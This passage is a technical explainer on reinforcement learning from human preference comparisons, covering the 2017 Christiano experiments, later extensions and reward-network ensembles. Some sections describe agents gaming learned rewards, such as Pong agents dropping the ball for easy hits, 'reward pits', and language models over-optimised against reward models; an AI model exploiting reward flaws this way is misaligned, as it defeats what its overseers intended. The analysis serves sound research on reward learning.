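Earlier preference methods relied on hand-made features and small tasks. Christiano and colleagues learned non-linear rewards for robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and for games using only the pixels. They asked people to compare short clips, which Wilson and co-workers had already used. This made it affordable to ask thousands of questions of contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

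Replacing linear rewards with a neural network also meant losing much of the theory. An algorithm can keep track of which linear rewards are consistent with a set of answers, but there is no comparably simple method for a network with tens of thousands of weights. The held-out answers, the adjustable penalty and the ensemble are practical substitutes, but none is proven to produce a good policy. NIPS accepted the paper in 2017. In the published reviews, the first reviewer noted that the paper had little theory and no guarantees, but recommended it because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments good.

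## What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on fifteen tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the reward from the agent and used it to measure how well the agent had learned. Eight of the tasks were simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning problems. In two of these, the agent had to balance a single or double pendulum, and in a third it had to move an arm to a target. In the other five, a robot had to travel to the right (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and the four-legged Ant). The remaining seven were the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

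For each task, some agents learned from a person's comparisons and others from a synthetic teacher's. Benchmark agents learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. In an Atari run, the benchmark agents received a reward at each of 50 million steps, while the human teachers made 5,500 comparisons. Most of these teachers were contractors who took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

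### Robots

With 700 labels, the robots' average performance on each of the eight tasks nearly matched that of agents trained on the true reward, but training was less stable and results varied more between runs. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than the true-reward agents.

Agents trained on the learned reward sometimes did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, which is surprising because the learned reward is only a copy. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives positive rewards to whatever usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets feedback earlier. A robot vacuum, for example, would get some reward for rolling towards its dock as well as for being there. Matthew Rahtz, who later reimplemented the system, saw a possible sign of this in Pong. He wrote in the notes to his code that the reward model seemed to give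 a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, even though the synthetic teacher counted only points. But the slight advantage is weak evidence for this explanation, because the learned rewards also had a different scale from the true ones and the agents trained on them had a different entropy bonus.

Depending on the task, 700 human labels were as useful as 350 to 700 error-free synthetic ones. One of the researchers labeled the Reacher and Cheetah comparisons because time was short, so those two results don't show how well the method would have worked with a contractor unfamiliar with it.

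### Atari games

The games were harder. The table gives approximate scores with synthetic labels, as Ibarz and colleagues list them, for the 2017 system and for their own version without demonstrations, which trained the policy with DQN instead of A2C. (The main text of the 2017 paper gives the robots' label counts of 350, 700 and 1,400 for the games too, apparently by mistake, since it discusses results with 3,300 labels a few lines later.)

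| Game | A2C, 3,300 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, they eventually got near that performance but learned more slowly. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they never reached it, although they improved a great deal and often passed the first level of Space Invaders. Christiano and colleagues mention a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", which is higher than the score in their table.

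More labels did not reliably help, and doubling them lowered the DQN agents' scores on BeamRider and Q\*bert. The choice of learning algorithm often mattered more than the number of labels. A low score may therefore mean that the policy failed to learn from a good reward model, rather than that the comparisons failed to convey the goal.

Agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic ones. One possible reason is that contractors worked at uneven times. If someone labels several hundred pairs of clips in one sitting, the clips all come from a short period of training and show much the same behaviour. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In their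 announcement, Leike and colleagues judged the results more harshly than the paper does, writing that the method "failed to work at all" on a couple of games such as Q\*bert and Breakout.

### When people taught better than the true reward

Training on human labels clearly worked better than training on synthetic labels in Ant, and it worked better than A2C training on the true reward in Enduro. Both results suggest that a person can supply useful information that the reward function lacks.

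For the Ant task, the researchers instructed contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Staying upright helps the robot learn to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The rule of putting posture first came from the researchers, so a program applying it might have taught the robot just as well.

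In Enduro, an agent scores by passing other cars, which A2C rarely manages through random exploration. Synthetic labels give the agent no guidance when the trajectories being compared have the same score, and the 2017 agents trained on these labels scored about zero. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and Leike and colleagues describe the eventual result as superhuman. However, the DQN agents scored 1,400 or more with synthetic labels, so a different learning algorithm could also solve the exploration problem that human guidance solved.

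Human teachers can also harm an agent's learning when they try to encourage progress. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, which combined comparisons with demonstrations, human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the human teacher cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a dangerous maze, the teacher penalised deaths even though they do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The teacher also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless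 behaviour.

Some of the gap came from labelling mistakes. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were wrong. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels at that rate, performance fell only a little in most games but badly in Montezuma's Revenge. Almost nothing in that game earns points, so few comparisons are informative and each error does more damage.

### Teaching a backflip

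Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours that had no reward function. The best known is a backflip by the one-legged Hopper. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip backwards and land upright. It had practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, while the 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of video, so the teacher saw roughly 1 per cent of the practice.

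OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand. At each step it gives

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v),$$

where $\omega$ is how fast the body is rotating backwards, $h$ is its height, $v$ is its backward speed, and $p$ measures how strongly the motors are driving the joints in the direction they are already moving. Rotation is the main ingredient, and the other terms increase its value. A robot rotating at 5 units with its body at a height of 1.2 earns 6.8 if $p$ and $v$ are zero. At half that height it still earns 5.9.

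The robot trained on this formula learned to flip, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. The formula contains no term for landing well. A bad landing lowers the robot's reward only if it makes the next rotation slower or lower, whereas a person comparing clips can prefer the cleaner landing. A designer could add a landing term, run the training again and look for the next fault, but two hours limited how many times this could be done.

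The backflip shows that comparisons can specify a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to describe. It is weaker evidence of how much time comparisons save, because it is one example, OpenAI judged the result by eye, and the teacher was one of the researchers. The researchers also labelled the comparisons for the other two behaviours. They taught the Half-Cheetah robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons in under an hour, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars with about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The Enduro agent kept almost exactly even with moving cars for much of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

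### Clips, single frames and scores

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered, using 700 synthetic labels for the robots and 5,500 for the games. Among other tests, they tried choosing pairs to compare at random, training a single reward network, and stopping label collection early. They also changed what the teacher compared and how.

On the robot tasks, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested comparisons of single steps instead of 1.5-second clips, with the same number of labels. Performance fell a great deal, and the paper estimates that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Short clips don't confuse the synthetic teacher, so the loss must come from each answer providing less information about the reward. A comparison of two clips covers between 30 and 120 steps, depending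 on the robot, while a comparison of two single steps covers only two. Longer clips also give people context, which often made Atari clips easier to compare than single frames.

Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The teacher gave each clip's exact total true reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips and is more precise than any human teacher could give.

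Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of rewards. Suppose one clip has a total reward of −100 because the robot falls, and two others have totals of 1 and 2. Predicting −90 for the fall adds 100 to the squared error. Predicting 1.5 for both of the others adds only 0.5, although it erases the difference that would teach the robot to move faster. Training on squared error therefore mainly reduces errors on the extreme clips. When training on comparisons, the reward model only has to predict that the fall is worse than the other two clips. Once it does so confidently, most of the remaining loss comes from comparing the better clips with each other.

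In the Atari games, scores and comparisons gave significantly different results on individual games, but neither was better overall. Rewards in these games were limited to between −1 and 1, so the reward model had to predict little more than their sign. This limit would not suit the robot tasks, where learning depends on how much better one movement is than another. The main practical reason for using comparisons is that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but neither experiment tested this.

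### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimate that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour. The computing estimate is based on one day's use of a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, at about $700 a month. The labour estimate is based on 5,000 labels in five hours at the US minimum wage. The same labels would take nearly seven hours and cost about $48 at the same wage if produced at the rate Ibarz and colleagues used, 750 labels an hour.

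"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concludes that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as the human feedback. Leike and colleagues were less satisfied in their announcement of the work, writing that the method needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task and that this number would have to fall before it suited real-world problems. The cost estimate also depends on cheap labour and a fast simulator. Each label costs far more if only a doctor or an engineer can judge the task, and a physical robot would take 70 hours to gather 70 hours of experience, which a fast simulator can generate in less time.

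The estimate also covers only one successful run. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz reports spending about $850 on computing to reproduce three results, mostly on experiments along the way.

### How far one run can be trusted

Every human-label result on the fifteen benchmark tasks comes from a single run, while the synthetic and true-reward curves are averages over five runs for the robots and three for the games. Reinforcement learning is unstable enough that the number of runs matters. Near the end of his project, Rahtz repeated a successful experiment on his simplest task, in which an agent learned to move a dot to the centre of a square. The same settings worked in only one of three runs.

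Small differences in performance between human and synthetic labels on a single game may be luck. The broad finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any one run. Agents trained on human labels learned most of the tasks, and the average results with synthetic labels show that a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons contain enough information to learn them.

Rahtz's independent, smaller-scale reproduction supports this. Besides moving the dot, his agents learned to play Pong from synthetic labels and to stay alongside other cars in Enduro from his own labels. The Enduro agent took about two and a half hours. He spent the first hour answering 500 questions about random driving, the reward model then trained for half an hour, and the policy trained for another hour while he continued to answer questions. He avoided the problem with changing backgrounds by ending the game before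 the weather changed.

Rahtz also left out several parts of the 2017 system, including the ensemble, the penalty on large weights, the falling rate of questions and the allowance for random answers. Apparently none of them is essential on tasks this simple. He did not attempt the robot tasks, where the 2017 results were strongest. He also doubted how much the Enduro reward model had to generalise, because his answers covered nearly every position of the car on the road, and a model that had only memorised which positions he preferred might have done as well.

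The project took eight months of spare time instead of the planned three. Most of the work was finding bugs, and getting even the supposedly simple dot task to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent that learns only from comparisons must produce good behaviour by chance before anyone can prefer it. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so nearly all the clips a teacher sees are pointless. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent three to nine recordings of an expert playing each game before asking for comparisons. Their study extends the 2017 work but is not an independent check of it, because several of them had worked on the earlier system.

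Their agent first learns to imitate the expert by adjusting its action values until the expert's action is worth more than any other by a fixed margin. The agent then plays, a teacher compares clips of its play, and the agent continues to learn from the reward model while keeping the demonstrations in its memory. In some experiments the demonstrations also supplied labels without the teacher's help. The program paired each early clip of the agent's play with a clip of the expert's and recorded the expert's as better, so the first 500 questions, with two clips each, produced 1,000 extra labels.

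"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) tested adding human demonstrations to the comparisons. It used six of the 2017 games and three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to outperform pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they had. In Q\*bert, demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than 6,800 labels alone. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, gave a significant improvement. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

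The table compares the expert's average score with those of two agents that both had the demonstrations. One agent learned from a synthetic teacher's comparisons, including the free labels, and the other learned from the true reward.

| Game | Expert | Agent with comparisons | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
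| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained with comparisons did better than the one trained with the true reward on Pong and Private Eye and worse on the other seven games. This is respectable, given that its teacher saw less than 1 per cent of its play. But it remained far below the expert in most games, and demonstrations hurt performance where the expert was poor. In Enduro, agents easily beat the expert, so imitating the expert held them back. In Breakout, the best strategy is to send the ball through a gap and bounce it behind the wall of bricks. The expert never did this, and labels that always preferred the expert's play made the agent worse.

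In Seaquest, the lack of information about the size of reward gaps also held the agent back. Surfacing with a full load of divers earns much more than shooting an enemy. To learn how much more from a teacher who never errs, the reward model needs comparisons involving clips with totals in between, such as a clip with one large reward beating a clip with five small ones. These comparisons may be very rare in a few thousand pairs of short clips.

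### Learning from fewer labels

Later researchers have tried to learn more from each of the teacher's answers. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained an agent that first explores without any labels, so the first questions put to the teacher are about varied behaviour instead of random twitching. The agent then reuses old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done with DQN. The paper compares PEBBLE with a version of the 2017 method over ten runs on simulated robot tasks. PEBBLE has since become a common starting point for other systems.

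Choosing better experience can also help. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train a model of the environment along with the reward model, and use it to predict the results of different actions. The agent picks actions that are predicted to earn a high reward or to lead to situations where its models are uncertain. Across ten simulated tasks, such as opening a door or hammering a nail, its success rate averaged 76 per cent over the whole of training. Two earlier methods given the same number of labels averaged about 61 per cent. A version that planned ahead but ignored uncertainty reached only 63 per cent, so most of the gain came from seeking out uncertain situations. Results varied by task, with 98 per cent for closing a door but only 30 per cent for hammering. All the labels came from a program that had access to the true reward.

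Labels from old tasks can also replace labels on a new one. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 human comparisons on each of a few old robot tasks, usually three, and none on the new task. The system turns each clip into a short list of numbers and records how the lists differ between the preferred and rejected clips. For each pair of clips from the new task, it finds the old pairs with the most similar differences and takes a weighted vote of their labels. Answers count for less when the match is poor. The new reward model also starts from one trained on the old tasks.

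The agents did as well as agents trained on the new task with perfect labels, and sometimes better. But the first group had a head start, because the agents with perfect labels had to learn the reward from scratch. When the labels came from a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' method also outperformed one in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, compared the clips in place of a person, though a newer model might give better answers.

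Wang and colleagues attribute their success to preferences that many tasks share, such as moving efficiently and handling objects steadily. These preferences don't determine a goal. For example, comparisons of a robot closing a drawer don't show whether a door should be open or shut. The method therefore depends on the new task resembling the old ones in the right respects. Labels on walking probably wouldn't be enough to teach a backflip, because someone would still need to specify what a backflip looks like.

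## The ensemble of reward networks

To save labels, the 2017 system trained three reward networks instead of one and showed the teacher the pairs of clips on which they disagreed most. It trained the policy on the average of the three networks' outputs. The average should be a steadier estimate of the reward than any single network gives, and the spread around it should show where the reward is still unknown. A system can use one without the other, for instance by averaging several networks but choosing pairs at random.

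### Three networks from one set of answers

If three networks of the same design learn from the same answers, they differ mainly because of their random starting weights. Christiano and colleagues also gave each network its own resample of the answers. From $n$ stored answers, the program draws $n$ times at random and puts each answer back before the next draw. Some answers therefore enter the resample several times and others never do. An answer escapes a single draw with probability $1 - 1/n$, and it escapes all $n$ draws with probability

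$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^n \;\to\; \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.368 .$$

The limit is a good approximation even for small $n$. The probability that a network's sample leaves out a given answer is 0.349 for 10 answers and 0.3676 for 700. With 700 answers, each network trains on about 443 of them and not on the other 257.

For each network, the system holds out a fraction $1/e$ of the labels to set the penalty on large weights. It probably uses this fraction because a resample drawn with replacement misses about that share of the labels. The missing labels have not influenced the network, so they can test it without extra labels. A label is missing from all three resamples with probability $1/e^3$, so together the networks still learn from about 95 per cent of the labels. Ibarz and colleagues kept the held-out fraction but used only one network, which therefore never learned from 37 per cent of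 its labels.

Resampling may not be necessary. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that different random starting weights were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions.

### Normalising and averaging

The 2017 system shifts and rescales each network's rewards separately before averaging them. Without this step, the network with the largest outputs would dominate the average. In the example below, networks 1 and 2 give the vacuum's dock a higher reward than the hall, while network 3 gives the hall a higher reward and has outputs on a scale about six times as large.

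| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Plain average | Average after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| Dock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Stairs | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.67 | −1.22 |

With the plain average, the vacuum goes to the hall. After normalising, each network counts equally and the dock has the higher average. The networks' outputs can differ in scale because each network has its own resample and its own penalty on large weights. However, if a network's outputs are small because it has found little pattern in the answers it was trained on, normalising enlarges its noise along with any signal.

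How much steadier the average is depends on whether the networks make the same mistakes. Suppose each network's error at some step has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two networks have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1 + 2\rho)}{3}.$$

Averaging three networks reduces the typical error to 58 per cent of a single network's if their errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to 82 per cent, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't fall at all. Some correlation is unavoidable, since about 63 per cent of the answers in one network's resample also appear in any other's. Correlation matters in the same way when an agent discovers a flaw in the reward. If only one network overrates some useless behaviour by 3, the average overrates it by 1, but if all three do, the average overrates it by 3 as well.

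Averaging also discards information about how much the networks disagree. If three normalised networks give a step rewards of 2, 0 and −2, the policy trains on a reward of 0, the same as for a step to which all three give 0. The 2017 policy was therefore neither rewarded nor penalised for behaviour on which the networks disagreed. The method used their disagreement only to choose which questions to ask.

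### Ignorance and toss-ups

To choose pairs for the teacher to compare, the selection program draws about ten times as many candidates as it will show. Each network predicts the teacher's preference for every candidate pair, and the program keeps the pairs whose predictions have the highest variance across the networks. Christiano et al. note that Daniel et al. (2014) used a similar method.

Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the teacher will prefer the left clip. The average is 0.5, and the variance is

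$$\frac{(0.9-0.5)^2 + (0.5-0.5)^2 + (0.1-0.5)^2}{3} = 0.107 .$$

For another pair, all three networks output 0.5, so the average is again 0.5 but the variance is zero. For the first pair, the answers so far are compatible with quite different rewards, and a new answer will be evidence against at least one of them. For the second, every network predicts that the teacher would choose each clip half the time. The clips might show two equally good drives to the dock, and one more answer would mostly reflect chance. A single network that outputs 0.5 cannot distinguish the two cases.

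This works only if the program uses probabilities. Shin and colleagues interpret the 2017 rule as a count of votes. If a fraction $p$ of the networks favours the left clip, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which for three networks can only be 0 or 0.222. Predictions of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 would then score 0.222, the maximum, even though all three are close to 0.5.

Information gain, which Myers and colleagues used for linear rewards, separates ignorance from toss-ups more directly. For an ensemble, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

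$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is large when the ensemble as a whole cannot predict the answer. The second term subtracts the part of that unpredictability that each network models as randomness in the teacher's answers.

| Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
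| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.060 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.63 bits | 0.043 | 0.24 bits |

Variance and information gain usually rank pairs similarly, but they order the last two pairs differently. In the last row, two networks are nearly certain of the answer, so an answer that contradicted them would be very informative. Variance is less sensitive to this near-certainty.

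### When disagreement misleads

Using disagreement to choose questions assumes that three networks are a fair sample of the rewards that fit the answers, but three is a very small sample. Suppose half of all the networks one could have trained would rate the left clip higher and half the right. Three networks drawn at random would still all agree a quarter of the time, and the program would then tend to skip the question even though the full set of networks is evenly split. The variance estimate is also rough. For normally distributed quantities, a variance estimated from three values has a standard error as large as the variance itself. A program that keeps the tenth of its candidates with the highest estimated variance will therefore keep some whose estimates are high only by chance.

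More networks would reduce this noise but not the errors that all of them share. If the vacuum's light has only ever come on at the dock, every network may learn to reward the light. If they do, they will all predict a high reward when the light later comes on in the hall, so the program won't ask for a comparison. Resampling the data doesn't help, because the light comes on only at the dock in every resample.

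The networks can also agree when the teachers don't, because every network fits a compromise to the pooled answers. If a pair divides the teachers evenly, the networks rate its two trajectories about equally. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicting labels by training four reward "experts" together. A further network uses the whole trajectory to set each expert's weight, so different experts can specialise in different kinds of behaviour. On average, this outperformed single reward models in each of three groups of tasks, though not on every task. But the weights depend only on the trajectory and not on who is judging it, so a trajectory still gets one compromise score when two teachers want opposite things from it.

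Another difficulty is that the networks may disagree most about clips that nobody can judge. The system discards "can't tell" answers, so the networks learn nothing from them and continue to disagree about similar clips, which the system may then select again. Short clips of Q\*bert, which people found confusing, might well cause this problem. Most of the simulated experiments could not reveal it because they used a synthetic teacher, which reads off the true reward and can always answer.

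*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes a simulated teacher that skips a question when both clips score too low. On a four-legged walking robot, agents that learned from this teacher did better than agents whose teacher answered every question perfectly, even though the program chose questions by disagreement among the reward networks. Skipped questions are therefore not always harmful, although this teacher skipped clips because they showed poor behaviour, not because they were hard to follow.

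### The value of an answer

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about the reward would not be quite the right one. The purpose of a question is to improve the policy, and some uncertainty makes no difference to what the agent should do. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and say that the ideal would be the expected value of information. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, this is

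$$\text{value}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J(\pi) \mid y]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[J(\pi)],$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the unknown true reward. The first term is the return the agent can expect if it picks its policy after hearing the answer, and the second is what it can expect if it picks now.

Suppose a vacuum can take one of two routes, and each of three networks is equally likely to be right. All three predict a return of 5 for route A. For route B they predict 8, 5 and −1, which average 4, so without further evidence the vacuum takes route A and expects 5. If an answer could show which network was right, the vacuum would take route B in the first case and could take route A in the other two. Its average return would be $(8+5+5)/3 = 6$, so the answer is worth $6 - 5 = 1$.

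Suppose the networks also give returns of −100, −80 and −60 to falling down the stairs backwards. They disagree far more about this than about route B, but the vacuum should avoid the stairs whichever network is right, so resolving the disagreement would not change what it should do. Ranking queries by disagreement would still put the staircase first. Information gain has the same flaw, since it measures how much an answer reveals about the reward, not how much it helps the agent choose what to do.

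Valuing a question exactly would take too much computation, because the system would have to find the best policy after each possible answer and repeat this for every candidate pair. Christiano and colleagues cite work on the idea by Akrour and co-workers (2012) and Krueger and co-workers (2016), but leave it for later research.

### Disagreement against random questions

The 2017 experiments tested the ensemble's two functions with two altered versions of the system. One kept the three networks but chose pairs at random. The other trained a single network and also chose pairs at random, since measuring disagreement requires more than one network. Comparing the full system with the first version shows the effect of choosing pairs by disagreement, and comparing the two altered versions shows the effect of averaging. Christiano and colleagues report that choosing by disagreement made performance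 worse on some tasks. They don't explain why, but it may be that the pairs with the most disagreement show unusual behaviour, so a reward model trained on them learns less about what the agent ordinarily does. The researchers' only comment on averaging is that early experiments had found the ensemble helpful.

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble. They write that its uncertainty estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed reward model updates. Their agents learned from a single reward network trained on randomly chosen clips, so the basic method can work without an ensemble.

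Disagreement did better in B-Pref. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE agents on the four-legged robot with several ways of choosing questions, each over ten runs. Besides random choice and ensemble disagreement, they tested the entropy of a single network's prediction and a "coverage" method that chooses questions to span the widest range of behaviour. They also combined uncertainty with coverage by shortlisting uncertain pairs and then choosing a varied set from the shortlist. Disagreement and entropy gave the best results. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

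When the simulated teacher could declare a tie, uncertain pairs produced more ties than randomly chosen pairs, yet the agents still learned more from them, so questions about close pairs were not wasted. Choosing pairs by entropy also beat random choice, even though entropy does not distinguish pairs the reward model knows too little about from pairs that are nearly tied. The usual explanation, that the ensemble can make this distinction, therefore does not fully account for the improvement on this robot.

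*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement in every experiment because it "reliably" gave the best policies in B-Pref's comparison. Lee and colleagues were more cautious and concluded that the effects of such design decisions vary with the task.

Shin and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, drawing both the questions and the training data from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. To check whether the learned reward mattered, they first trained agents with a reward of zero everywhere. On many standard tasks, these agents did about as well as agents trained with the true reward, because the algorithm largely copied the recorded behaviour. That left five tasks on which the choice of questions could make a real difference. The table shows average scores over three runs with a synthetic teacher, where 100 is the score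 of an agent trained on the true reward and 0 is the score of a random policy.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 |

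Ensemble disagreement was the best method on three tasks and beat random questions on four. The paper's discussion reports that it beat them on all five, but the paper's figures for merging traffic show random questions ahead by 21 points. The very high kitchen score for information gain deserves little weight, because the agent trained on the true reward scored only about 0.3 there before rescaling, so rescaling makes small differences look large.

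The last column shows results for a substitute that takes less computation than an ensemble. A single network evaluates each clip several times with different units switched off, and the program treats the varying outputs as if they came from different networks. With uncertainty estimated this way, the same selection rule did worse than random choice on four of the five tasks. Asking about uncertain pairs helps only if the uncertainty estimates are good.

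Shin and colleagues also ran a small study with six people. Each answered 100 randomly chosen questions about the medium maze, and the program then selected from those answers. Ensemble disagreement again performed best, with an unscaled score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. It's encouraging that the result held with human labels, but a study of six people and one maze is too small to be conclusive.

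More recent results suggest that the choice of questions often matters less than other decisions. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for teachers with conflicting preferences, compared random questions with the highest-entropy pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. The selected questions brought a modest gain, but random ones achieved most of the attainable return without the extra computation. With the number of questions fixed, the amount of behaviour each one covered mattered considerably more than which clips the program picked.

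### Disagreement as a bonus

An agent can also use disagreement to decide where to go, so that uncertain behaviour turns up in clips and a teacher can judge it. In 2022 Liang and co-workers proposed this under the name RUNE, which adds a bonus to the learned reward wherever the networks in the ensemble disagree. A simple version of such a reward is

$$r(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \lambda\,\sigma_r(s,a),$$

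where $\bar r$ is the average of the networks' rewards, $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation and $\lambda$ is positive. In the earlier example, a step with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 no longer looks ordinary. Its standard deviation is 1.63, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it earns a bonus of about 0.8.

In the experiments of Nabail and colleagues, UBP2 outperformed two earlier methods, RUNE and one without a bonus for reward uncertainty, which performed about equally well. UBP2 gives bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the effects of actions and long-term value. Removing only the reward bonus lowered its average from 76.1 to 75.5 per cent, and performance rose on four of the ten tasks. The effect also depended on which other bonuses were present. Adding the reward bonus to a version with only the value bonus lowered the average by 2.7 points, while adding it to a version with only the bonus for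 uncertain effects raised it by 3.5. With five runs per version and large variation between them, these figures give little reason to think that reward uncertainty alone is a dependable guide to exploration.

UBP2's method of choosing questions mattered more. Without it, the average fell to 69.3 per cent. The program scores each pair by adding the ensemble's average predicted probability that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of those predictions. Nabail and colleagues describe this as favouring clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. But under this formula, a pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.83, while a pair with unanimous predictions of 0.99 scores 0.99, so the program would choose the second pair even though the ensemble already agrees on the answer. The score also depends on which clip comes first.

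Even so, the rule outperformed both disagreement and entropy on the difficult tasks where Nabail and colleagues compared them. Agents whose questions were chosen by entropy almost never succeeded in opening a door, although entropy had been among the best methods in B-Pref. The ranking of these methods evidently differs between systems, and the gain in UBP2 cannot come only from asking about whatever is least certain.

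### Disagreement as a penalty

A bonus makes sense while a teacher is still there to correct the agent. Once the labels have run out, nobody corrects the reward where the networks disagree, so it may be wiser to make $\lambda$ negative to keep the agent away from those places. Researchers have tried this mainly with language models, to guard against over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

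Suppose three reward models all score one answer 2, but score a second answer 5, 3 and −1. The plain average favours the second answer, by 2.33 to 2. A cautious rule that uses the lowest score favours the first, by 2 to −1. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The second answer's variance is 6.2, so a multiplier of 0.1 lowers its score to 1.7, below the first answer's 2.

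Coste et al. (2023) tested both cautious rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. When the language model generated many answers and the ensemble picked the best, the rules practically eliminated over-optimisation, even after the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels. When they used reinforcement learning to train the language model against the ensemble, the rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

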